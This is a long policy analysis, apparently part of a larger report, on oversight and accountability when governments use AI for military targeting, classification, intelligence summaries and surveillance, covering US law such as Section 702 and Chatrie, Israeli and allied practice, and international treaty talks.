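A pilot programme announced in October 2026 could affect who sees the originals. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Deputy Secretary Feinberg signed a memo ordering a small trial of automated classification within six months. The trial will use a set of Air Force tools called the Automated Classification Management Environment. If it succeeds, the system is to become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have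 made until now.

The department has good reasons to try using software to review and classify records. An Air Force notice described frequent over-classification, high error rates and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. According to Feinberg's memo, the current procedures delay the release of information and erode public trust. If software cleared the backlog and marked fewer records as secret, outside overseers would benefit.

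But automated classification could spread errors faster. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warned that a system could release something sensitive without anyone noticing, or let an adversary piece together a secret from many harmless fragments. Over-classification is worse for oversight, and a model trained on past decisions could learn to over-classify as well as to apply the rules. An executive order of 2009 forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal lawbreaking or error or to prevent embarrassment, but that rule depends on a person's motive, and software doesn't have motives. The Pentagon did not immediately tell DefenseScoop which models it would use. A sensible trial would have people outside the programme recheck a random sample of the system's decisions and publish how often it classified too much or too little.

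### Secrecy and cleared review

Much of the secrecy around targeting is justified. A published target list would warn the people on it, and an informant whose name was published could be arrested. Details of the software are sensitive too. If Iran knew which images or documents Maven relied on most, it could plant false ones, or hide missiles in buildings that the software was likely to mark as schools. Commanders also worry that staff who expect outsiders to read every message will stop writing candidly.

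These reasons for secrecy apply much less to the figures that overseers most need. An enemy learns little from the share of nominations that reviewers rejected last year, or from the number that were based on files more than five years old. The need for secrecy also fades with time, because a target list is most sensitive before the strikes and an inquiry usually begins after them.

Reviewers with security clearances can examine records that must stay secret on the public's behalf. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988, is a useful model. Its members and staff inspect the plants where the Department of Energy makes and maintains nuclear weapons. The board cannot give orders, but it publishes its recommendations, and the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject each one. JASON, a group of cleared academic scientists who have advised the government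 since 1960, is a weaker model because it generally studies what its sponsors ask it to.

A similar board for targeting could choose its own cases. If it drew 300 nominations at random each quarter, and 1 percent of all nominations had a serious fault, it would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. At four hours per nomination, the reviews would take 1,200 hours a quarter, enough work for two or three full-time reviewers. The board could publish the error rate and the kinds of fault while keeping the targets secret. To avoid repeating the mistakes of the people it was checking, it would have to see the retrieved documents and standing instructions as well as the signed nomination.

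Cleared outside reviewers would need fixed terms and a legal right to the records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose cleared members review counter-terrorism programmes, lost its quorum in January 2025 when President Trump removed its three Democratic members. Reviewers can also grow close to the people they review, and the public cannot easily tell when that has happened. A duty to publish figures in the same form every year would help, because people without clearances could then see a sudden gap or an implausible improvement.

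## What changes when the model is used for intelligence and surveillance?

An inquiry into a strike starts with a damaged building, a date and the name of whoever approved the target, but an inquiry into surveillance often has none of these. Suppose a language model summarises some intercepted messages and wrongly connects a student with a suspect. Someone reads the summary and flags the student. Because of that flag, border officers may question the student at every airport for years and a consulate may refuse a relative's visa, perhaps without ever seeing the summary. Each office plays only a small part, so there may be no single decision for an inquiry to review.

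Remedy is the first part of accountability to fail, because people who don't know that an agency searched their records cannot complain about it. American courts also make it hard to sue on suspicion alone. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. The lawyers, journalists and activists who sued could not show that the government was intercepting their own messages.

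### Summaries, searches and drafts

The Associated Press reported in 2024 that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, the CIA's chatbot. Osiris wrote annotated summaries of unclassified material that was publicly or commercially available, and answered follow-up questions.

In 2024, Homeland Security Investigations, the part of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) that pursues cross-border crime, tested a language model for searching and summarising its investigative reports. The Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory for 2025 lists a Palantir service that uses language models to translate and summarise tips the public sends to ICE. A tip is an accusation, sometimes motivated by a grudge, and a short summary can easily leave out the sentence that reveals the motive.

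Some American police forces use Axon's Draft One to draft officers' reports from body-camera audio. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found in 2025 that Draft One did not keep the original draft, so a defence lawyer could not tell which words came from the officer. California now requires police to keep that draft.

The public knows about ICE's tip service because civilian agencies, unlike intelligence agencies, have to publish inventories of their AI. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the United States, has disclosed little about using language models on them. The most detailed account of such use comes from Israel.

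### The Israeli model trained on intercepted calls

In March 2025, *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and *The Guardian*, reported that Unit 8200 was building its own large language model. Three Israeli security sources confirmed the project, and one said the unit had trained the model on 100 billion words of Arabic, some of it from intercepted Palestinian conversations. An intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader had described it in a little-noticed public lecture the year before.

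The unit wanted its own model because commercial ones handled formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects. Calls that revealed no secrets, such as a man telling a friend that he is waiting outside the school, were still useful because they helped train the model on how people talk. Most of the people whose words trained the model therefore need not have been suspected of anything.

The sources expected the model to answer questions about particular people. Ori Goshen, whose company AI21 Labs had employees working on the project as reservists, said an officer could use such a model to find out whether two people had ever met. He warned, however, that the answers often make no sense. It was unclear in 2025 whether the army had begun using the model.

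The unit already used smaller language models to transcribe calls, translate them into Hebrew and pick out people who expressed anger at the occupation or a wish to attack Israelis. Commanders in the West Bank could read the results and choose whom to arrest without knowing Arabic or waiting for the unit's language specialists. One source said that sometimes a commander simply "wants 100 arrests per month in his area".

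The Israeli military declined to answer specific questions, but it told +972 Magazine that professionals oversee any such tool through a "rigorous process" to ensure "maximum accuracy". According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israeli military reservists using expertise gained at Google, Meta and Microsoft*, the military told *The Guardian* that it "deploys various intelligence methods" against terrorism. These replies don't address the sources' main worry, the number of arrests the tools made possible. Better accuracy might not reduce that number. The army can hold a Palestinian without charge for renewable six-month terms, on evidence the detainee never sees, so even an obvious mistranslation could go unchallenged.

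Training on intercepts also makes an audit harder. When software retrieves documents for a model, an investigator can ask which ones it used. But a model trained on an intercepted conversation can produce a claim about someone without using any retrieved document, and deleting the recording would not remove what the model had learned from it.

### One question to a database

American agencies hold huge collections of records that nobody has had time to read. In a report declassified in 2023, advisers to the director of national intelligence acknowledged that openly sold data now covers nearly everyone and is as sensitive as information agencies once had to collect person by person. A language model lets an analyst search such records by asking a question in ordinary language.

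Suppose an FBI analyst types, "Which people at Saturday's anti-war protest in Columbus have been in touch with anyone in Iran?" The software takes four steps:

1. It searches location records that the FBI bought from a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal information, and finds 2,300 phones near the protest.
2. It uses other purchased records to match the phones to names and numbers.
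3. It searches for those numbers in messages collected under Section 702.
4. It writes a paragraph about each of the 41 people it connects with Iran.

The software might do this in a few minutes. An analyst who needed five minutes per phone would have spent about 190 hours, or nearly five working weeks, and a supervisor would have wanted a good reason for spending that much time.

The software can also be right about almost every phone and still produce a bad list. Suppose 18 of the protesters really had been in contact with someone in Iran, mostly relatives. If the software wrongly links 1 percent of the other protesters to someone in Iran, it adds 23 people to the list. The analyst then sees only a plausible paragraph for each of 41 people, more than half of whom are there by mistake.

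### Does buying the records require a warrant?

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and a search usually requires a judge's warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. In *Chatrie v. United States*, police looking for a bank robber had obtained location records from Google for phones near the scene. The Court ruled on 29 June 2026 and extended *Carpenter*'s protection to location tracking of any length, as Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* explains.

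In both cases, the government had compelled a company to hand over records. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* (2026) points out that neither case decided whether the government may buy such records instead. The majority wrote that police intrude on a person's privacy when they "demand" the information, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026), and an agency that buys records from a willing seller does not demand them.

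The FBI's lawyers could therefore argue that a broker who sells records willingly hasn't been searched. *End-Running Warrants* quotes a statement in which the Defense Intelligence Agency took this view after *Carpenter*. The paper also found that such purchases broke no existing statute. Tokson (2024), in *Government Purchases of Private Data*, found that most government bodies that had considered whether the Fourth Amendment applies to these purchases concluded that it doesn't, though some disagreed.

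*Chatrie* strengthened the protesters' argument. They did not sell anything, and the privacy at stake is theirs. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that ordinary phone use does not count as sharing information that can then "be freely passed on to the government" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That reasoning applies about as well to a sale as to a court order. But the Court did not rule on sales, and until a court does, agencies can keep treating purchases as lawful.

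US government agencies buy a lot of personal data. The Brennan Center (2026) lists the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Department of Homeland Security, the Pentagon and the Internal Revenue Service among the agencies that have reportedly bought location data. This Week in Security reports that the NSA buys records of people's web browsing. In 2024 the House passed a bill to require a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

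### Searching the intercepted messages

Section 702 allows agencies to target only foreigners abroad, but they also collect Americans' side of conversations with those targets. FBI staff may search the stored messages for information about an American if they can reasonably expect to find foreign intelligence. Since 2024 the law has required them to record a reason and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and the Justice Department must audit the searches.

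The analyst's question doesn't name an American, so it might not look like a search for one. But the software then looked up the numbers of 2,300 people, most of them presumably Americans. If each lookup counts as a search, the FBI needed a proper reason for every one, and a person's attendance at a protest is not a reason to expect that searching for them will turn up foreign intelligence. If only the typed question counts as a search, the official statistics might show one search or none.

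Simpler software has already caused this problem. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) describes how the FBI used a "filtering" tool in 2024 to search for Americans' messages without counting the searches, recording reasons or getting approval. The Justice Department shut the tool down in early 2025. In March 2026 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews the programme in secret, reportedly found that the FBI had another such tool and that the NSA and CIA had similar ones. The court ordered the agencies to re-engineer these tools, according to The American Prospect (2026). No public information suggests that any of the tools used a language model.

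Earlier mistakes are also relevant to how agencies should set up a chatbot. Lawfare reports that the court found about 278,000 improper FBI searches in 2022, partly because staff ran searches in large batches and some databases included the intercepted messages by default. A chatbot connected to every database its user is allowed to open would recreate both conditions. The analyst in Columbus may not have realised that the chatbot would search the intercepted messages to answer the question.

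Even a properly approved search may be unconstitutional. In 2019 an appeals court in New York suggested that searching stored messages for information about an American could be a separate Fourth Amendment event from collecting them. In December 2024 a district judge in Brooklyn held in the same case that such searches need a warrant or a recognised exception. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* notes that the surveillance court has rejected the argument. Because the FBI works under procedures which that court approves, it can carry out a search that the Brooklyn judge would consider illegal.

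The statute expired on 12 June. According to Michigan Public (2026), Congress seemed to be moving towards a three-year extension until Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats refused to renew the law while Pulte was Trump's choice. Existing court orders allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress meets.

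### Putting lawful records together

Even if the FBI acquired every record lawfully, combining them into 41 profiles could be unlawful. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids agencies to keep records of how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights, and a list of protesters is such a record. But the act makes an exception for authorised law enforcement, and the FBI would invoke it.

This uncertainty makes it important who interprets "lawful" in an "any lawful use" clause, or in NSPM-11's ban on unlawful surveillance. Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA official writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, considers it unresolved whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what is lawful, and argues that Congress should. For now the executive mostly decides, because its lawyers interpret the rules first and few of the people affected ever find out enough to go to court.

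### Sources and confidence

A lawful search can still produce bad intelligence. Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets the standards for written analysis. The director of national intelligence issued the current version in 2015. It requires analysts to describe how good their sources are, separate their own judgement from what the sources reported, and consider other explanations.

The directive also assigns probability ranges to words of likelihood. "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent, and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. Confidence is separate and depends on the quality of the evidence. An analyst may think an attack is likely but have low confidence in that judgement because it rests on one informant whom nobody has met.

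A language model can break these rules without inventing anything. Suppose three reports say that a man in Columbus raises money for an Iranian militia, and all three came originally from one of his business rivals. A summary saying that "multiple sources report" the fundraising would mislead the reader about how well supported the claim is, because there is only one source. Analysts have made this mistake without AI. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, nearly 100 American intelligence reports about mobile biological weapons laboratories came from a single informant, codenamed Curveball, who had made up his account. But a person who reads the three reports in full might notice that their source descriptions match, while a short summary tends to leave those descriptions out.

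An invented source is easier to catch than a real report that doesn't contain the claim attributed to it. Anyone who looks up an invented report number will find that no such report exists. To catch a misattributed claim, the reader has to open the report and check the relevant passage, which is the work people use summaries to avoid.

The model's use of the word "likely" is also a problem. It meets the directive's standard only if the claims the model labels that way turn out to be true 55 to 80 percent of the time, and an agency would have to test whether they do. Otherwise the word reflects the style of the model's training text, and the next reader may take it for a professional estimate.

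Agencies could fix some of this by having the software include each report's source description in every summary and count original sources instead of documents. However, the directive covers only the intelligence agencies, which do not include ICE, so its standards do not protect an ICE agent reading a summary of a tip.

### The case that existing law is enough

The agencies' strongest argument for Section 702 is that it produces intelligence they could not easily replace. According to Lawfare, the NSA reported in 2024 that 60 percent of the articles in the president's daily briefing drew on Section 702. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) describes a report in which the staff of a federal privacy board credit the data with helping diplomats bring American hostages home. The staff also warn that an agent who hesitates to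 search the data for information about an American could miss a threat.

The programme's defenders also argue that enough people already check it. The surveillance court reviews the procedures each year, and the intelligence director's office (ODNI) points out that the court must consider past compliance and appoint outside lawyers to advise it. The Senate Republican Leader's office (2026) circulated an editorial giving a compliance rate of 98.6 percent. The FBI's reported searches for Americans fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025.

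The agencies can argue that it would be odd to deny American investigators data that any company or foreign government can buy. The intelligence agencies adopted a policy in 2024 that requires extra safeguards for the most sensitive purchases, but not a warrant.

The argument about intelligence value is sound, but it does not show that requiring a warrant for searches about Americans would destroy that value, because the requirement would not affect searches about foreigners. The compliance figures are weaker evidence because nobody counted or audited the searches made with the filtering tools, so the totals and the compliance rate cannot include them. A government purchase of someone's location history differs from an advertiser's because the government can arrest that person.

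### The privacy watchdogs

The argument that existing law is enough depends on outsiders being able to see how the agencies use it. The surveillance court did find the problem with the filtering tools, but its March opinion is still secret. Baratta (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the government had until 13 September to release it. EPIC has sued to obtain it. Congress is debating whether to renew the programme while the public cannot read the court's most recent findings about it.

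Internal checks have also shrunk. In May 2025 *The New York Times* reported that the FBI had closed its Office of Internal Auditing, which monitored compliance with the rules on such searches. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security cut nearly all the jobs in its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, which handled complaints from the public.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose staff wrote the report praising Section 702, has had only one member, the Republican Beth Williams, since the dismissals of January 2025. It needs three of its five seats filled to open or close a project, according to The Record, although its staff can continue work that the full board had approved. An investigation into agencies' use of language models would presumably have to wait unless it fitted within an existing project.

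Critics such as the American Civil Liberties Union dismissed the April report as the work of one member. Its findings may still be right, and the board's staff could see classified records that the critics could not. But people took the board's earlier reports seriously because members from both parties had examined the same evidence and published their disagreements.

Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that their removal was illegal, and the government appealed. Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reported that the D.C. Circuit put the appeal on hold that October until the Supreme Court decided whether the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission at will.

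In June 2026 the Supreme Court expanded the president's power to fire members of independent agencies, overturning a precedent that had protected some of them for 90 years, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*. The ruling makes the board members' case harder, though they can still argue that their board only reviews and advises, whereas the commission in the Supreme Court case enforces the law. Their appeal was still undecided in mid-November, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the court to side with them.

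## What other governments and international bodies require?

American allies use some of the same targeting software as the United States, but under different rules. Britain, most other NATO members and China are parties to Additional Protocol I, whose Article 36 requires them to check that any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" is lawful. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only ranks targets is a means or method of warfare, so the duty may not cover it.

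### Britain

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued its directive on AI, *JSP 936*, in November 2024. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, so it would apply to a system like Maven, which falls outside the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. Project teams must assess and document ethical risks throughout a system's life, and the riskiest projects need more senior approval.

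An inquiry could use those documents to find out who had accepted a system and what they knew about its faults. The documents would be less useful for investigating a single strike, because the directive governs AI projects and not individual target nominations. The ministry can also rewrite the directive without asking Parliament.

Britain is trying to speed up targeting. Its 2025 defence review promised £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" that would connect sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027. The Ministry of Defence has a poor record of checking the results of its strikes. It has acknowledged one civilian death from its long air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, a figure that the monitoring group Airwars disputes.

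The House of Commons Defence Committee can question ministers but cannot force them to hand over secret files. A statutory public inquiry can compel evidence and hear secret testimony in private. A judge opened one in 2023 into alleged unlawful killings by British special forces in Afghanistan. The BBC had reported that special forces staff deleted data from a server shortly before military police were due to examine it. If a unit under investigation holds the only copy of its records, it can delete them before an inquiry uses its legal powers to obtain them.

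British law is clearer than American law on bulk personal data. An intelligence agency that wants to keep and search a large set of personal records generally needs a warrant approved by a minister and a judicial commissioner, even if it bought the records. A 2024 amendment relaxed this requirement for data in which people have little expectation of privacy.

### NATO, Israel and China

NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, including accountability and "traceability", and revised its AI strategy in 2024. In March 2025 it bought a version of Maven that includes language models, for use by the command that runs its operations. NATO described the purchase as one of its fastest, completed six months after it set out its requirements. NATO's announcement did not include the price, test results or what records the system would keep.

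Israel has published no equivalent of *JSP 936*. Its military says that analysts must examine each target independently, but former officers dispute this in the case of Lavender. The Israeli Supreme Court set a stricter formal standard in 2006, requiring the army to have well-verified information before a targeted killing and requiring an independent investigation afterward. Applying that ruling to thousands of targets would require records of how staff chose each one, and it is not publicly known whether such records exist.

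Very little is publicly known about Chinese practice. In a 2022 paper for the United Nations, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, indiscriminate, impossible to switch off, free of human involvement throughout, and able to evolve on their own. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban limited to it would barely restrict China. In 2024, China and the United States agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Reuters reported the same year that researchers, some of them at military institutes, had adapted Meta's Llama model for intelligence work and operational decisions. The report did not show that any Chinese unit was using the adapted model.

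| | Who must approve | What is recorded | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Senior officials for risky AI systems; commanders for strikes, within limits ministers set | Risk assessments for each system; no published rule for each target | Parliament, in part; a public inquiry if ministers set one up |
| NATO | Allied commanders, with each member free to refuse a strike | "Traceability" as a principle | Mainly the member states |
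| Israel | Commanders, after analysts' checks | Not public | Military lawyers and the Supreme Court |
| China | Not public; the Communist Party's military commission commands the armed forces | Not public | No known independent body |

### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company operates them. EU treaties leave national security to member states. The exclusion covers only exclusive use, so the act applies if police use a military system to look for a burglar. A company that sells a general-purpose model to the European public must document it and, for the most capable models, assess serious risks. But those documents would reveal little about how an army had configured the model.

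European armies have to follow the law of war and, in some operations abroad, the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law applies when a government orders phone companies to keep or hand over customers' data for national security, but not when an intelligence agency intercepts messages itself.

### The talks in Geneva

The longest-running international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980s treaty with 128 parties. A group of governmental experts has led the work on "lethal autonomous weapon systems" since 2017. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes growing support for a two-tier approach, which would ban systems that cannot comply with the law of war and restrict the rest.

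The experts spent much of 2025 on definitions. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal", while most states feared it would exempt weapons that only injure people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, to exclude guided missiles. Most other states thought selecting a target already involved identifying it. Neither definition would cover Maven, because a person still orders the strike.

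In September 2026 the group agreed on a text by consensus. The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reports that the Dutch government called the text a significant breakthrough. Løvold calls it heavily watered down in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

The convention's Seventh Review Conference then had to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. Løvold, who favours one, describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both terms, and by 3:30 they had been removed. The final decision is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states put off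 deciding whether the instrument will be legally binding.

This is a small step because Russia or the United States can block a binding text in 2028 as easily as in 2026. The Swiss chair, however, called it a "significant step forward".

### Votes, summits and a declaration

The General Assembly's resolutions on these subjects do not bind states, though no single state can veto them. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted its third resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Russia, Belarus, Burundi and North Korea voted against it, although the United States had voted for the previous year's text. China abstained. In 2026 the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 163 states in favour of a further resolution.

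A separate series of UN resolutions, led by the Netherlands and South Korea, deals with military AI more broadly. The first, in 2024, affirmed that international law applies throughout the life of military AI systems and asked for states' views on uses other than autonomous weapons. The second, which Britain co-sponsored, passed in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States voted for the first but against the second. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the US delegation as fearing "centralized control over a critical technology". South Korea's official website reports that a third followed in autumn 2026 (*UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, 2026). That was presumably the committee vote, because the full Assembly usually votes in December.

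The second resolution led to a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN gathering on military AI as a whole. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants discussed Maven's use in Iran and decision-support systems generally. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary exchange of information. Russia rejected anything binding, and the United States did not attend.

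Governments have also made voluntary commitments outside the UN. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024. The declaration expressly covers decision-support systems. It calls for senior officials to oversee high-consequence uses, for auditable methods and data, and for training against automation bias. Nobody checks whether states comply.

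The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague the same year, produced a call to action that both the United States and China supported. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

| Track | Covers decision support? | Binding? | Latest position |
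|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva expert group | No | Undecided | Text due by the end of 2028 |
| Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons | No | No | 164–6–7 in 2025; 163 in favour in 2026 |
| Assembly resolutions on military AI | Yes | No | 167–5–5 in 2025; third text in 2026 |
| Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command | Only in nuclear systems | No | 118–9–44, in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) |
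| REAIM summits | Yes | No | 35 of 85 states in 2026 |
| Political declaration | Yes | No | Nearly 60 states by late 2024 |

Only the Geneva group is working on a text that might become binding, and that text would not cover the software used in Iran.

### What the Red Cross recommends

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and those designed to attack people. The treaty would limit other autonomous weapons' targets, where and for how long they operate, and their use near civilians. It would also require that a person be able to step in and switch them off.

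The ICRC has separate advice on software that informs decisions to use force. It says such software should support human decision-making and not replace it, and that people must make the legal judgements themselves. They also need to be able to question the software's output, and their ability to do so depends on the software's design, their training and the time they have. The ICRC has suggested that armed forces may sometimes need to slow a decision down, and that some tasks may be unsuitable for AI.

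That last recommendation conflicts most directly with what commanders want from Maven. It is also the most useful, because a reviewer with one minute per nomination cannot question much, however well designed the software is. On 24 November 2026 the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the Security Council that no "weapon, technology or method of war" should put fighting beyond human control (ICRC, 2026). "Technology" is broad enough to include a targeting assistant, but no government has proposed a treaty based on the ICRC's advice about such software.

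### Does the world need a treaty?

Jurist reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding treaty or are open to one. These states' best argument is that the law of war assumes a person weighs the facts of each attack. A commander who launched a weapon hours earlier cannot be consulted again on whether its attack is still proportionate. States disagree on what the law requires. Bruun and colleagues report that Austria and Pakistan consider human control and judgement implicit in existing law, whereas the United States considers them useful guidance but not a legal duty. A treaty could settle this disagreement before a disputed strike.

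Russia argues that existing law already governs these weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary norms to new prohibitions. The strongest argument for their position is that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every weapon, including future ones. A treaty has to define what it bans, and the definition may soon be out of date or rule out a system that would have killed fewer civilians. The countries with the most advanced weapons may also refuse to join.

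Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the Geneva process, as other governments did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those bans discouraged even some countries that never joined from using the weapons. But Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have recently left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, so a ban can lose members when they most want the weapon.

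The disagreement over human control is a good reason to write a new rule for autonomous weapons. On decision support, the defenders of existing law are right about the substance, since the duty to verify targets already applied at Minab. But international law lacks a clear duty to test the software, record each target nomination and let an outsider read the records. A treaty limited to those duties would not ban any weapons, though it would still have to overcome the objection to outside scrutiny of secret operations.

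### When an ally supplies the target

Suppose the command in the invented case passes the warehouse as a target to an ally, whose pilots carry out the strike. The ally receives coordinates, a photograph and the claim that the building "is used to store munitions". It cannot see the nine-year-old file, the model's instructions or the newer report that the software left out. The state supplying the target may have forbidden its agencies to share the sources with foreigners, and it might not disclose that a language model wrote the claim.

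The ally is still responsible for its own strike. Its planners have their own duty to verify the target, and if it has joined the International Criminal Court, its officers fall under that court's jurisdiction. They could argue that no further check was feasible because their partner withheld the evidence, but that argument becomes weaker each time the partner's targets turn out to be wrong.

Dutch forces have already faced a version of this problem without AI. In June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives inside devastated the neighbourhood and killed at least 70 civilians. A Dutch officer could have vetoed the target, but a veto is of little use without the means to check the target. An independent commission found in 2025 that the Netherlands had depended heavily on American information.

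In 2009 a German colonel ordered American jets to bomb two hijacked fuel tankers near Kunduz, killing many civilians. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Hanan v. Germany* (2021) that Germany had a duty to investigate the strike and had done so adequately. A European state that uses AI to nominate a target may therefore have to explain the choice even if another country carries out the strike.

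A state that only supplies intelligence can be responsible for helping with an unlawful attack. Under the International Law Commission's articles, it is responsible only if it knew the circumstances of the attack, which gives it a reason not to ask how its partner will use the information. The risk of being held responsible can still affect cooperation. CNN reported in November 2025 that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it considered the American strikes on them illegal. The American secretary of state denied the report.

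Allies could agree on a minimum description to accompany every shared target. It would give the dates of the oldest and newest evidence, the number of original sources, any conflict between them, and whether a model wrote or ranked the nomination. This information need not reveal an informant or a satellite's capabilities. The supplying state would also have to keep the full record so that investigators from both countries could request it later.
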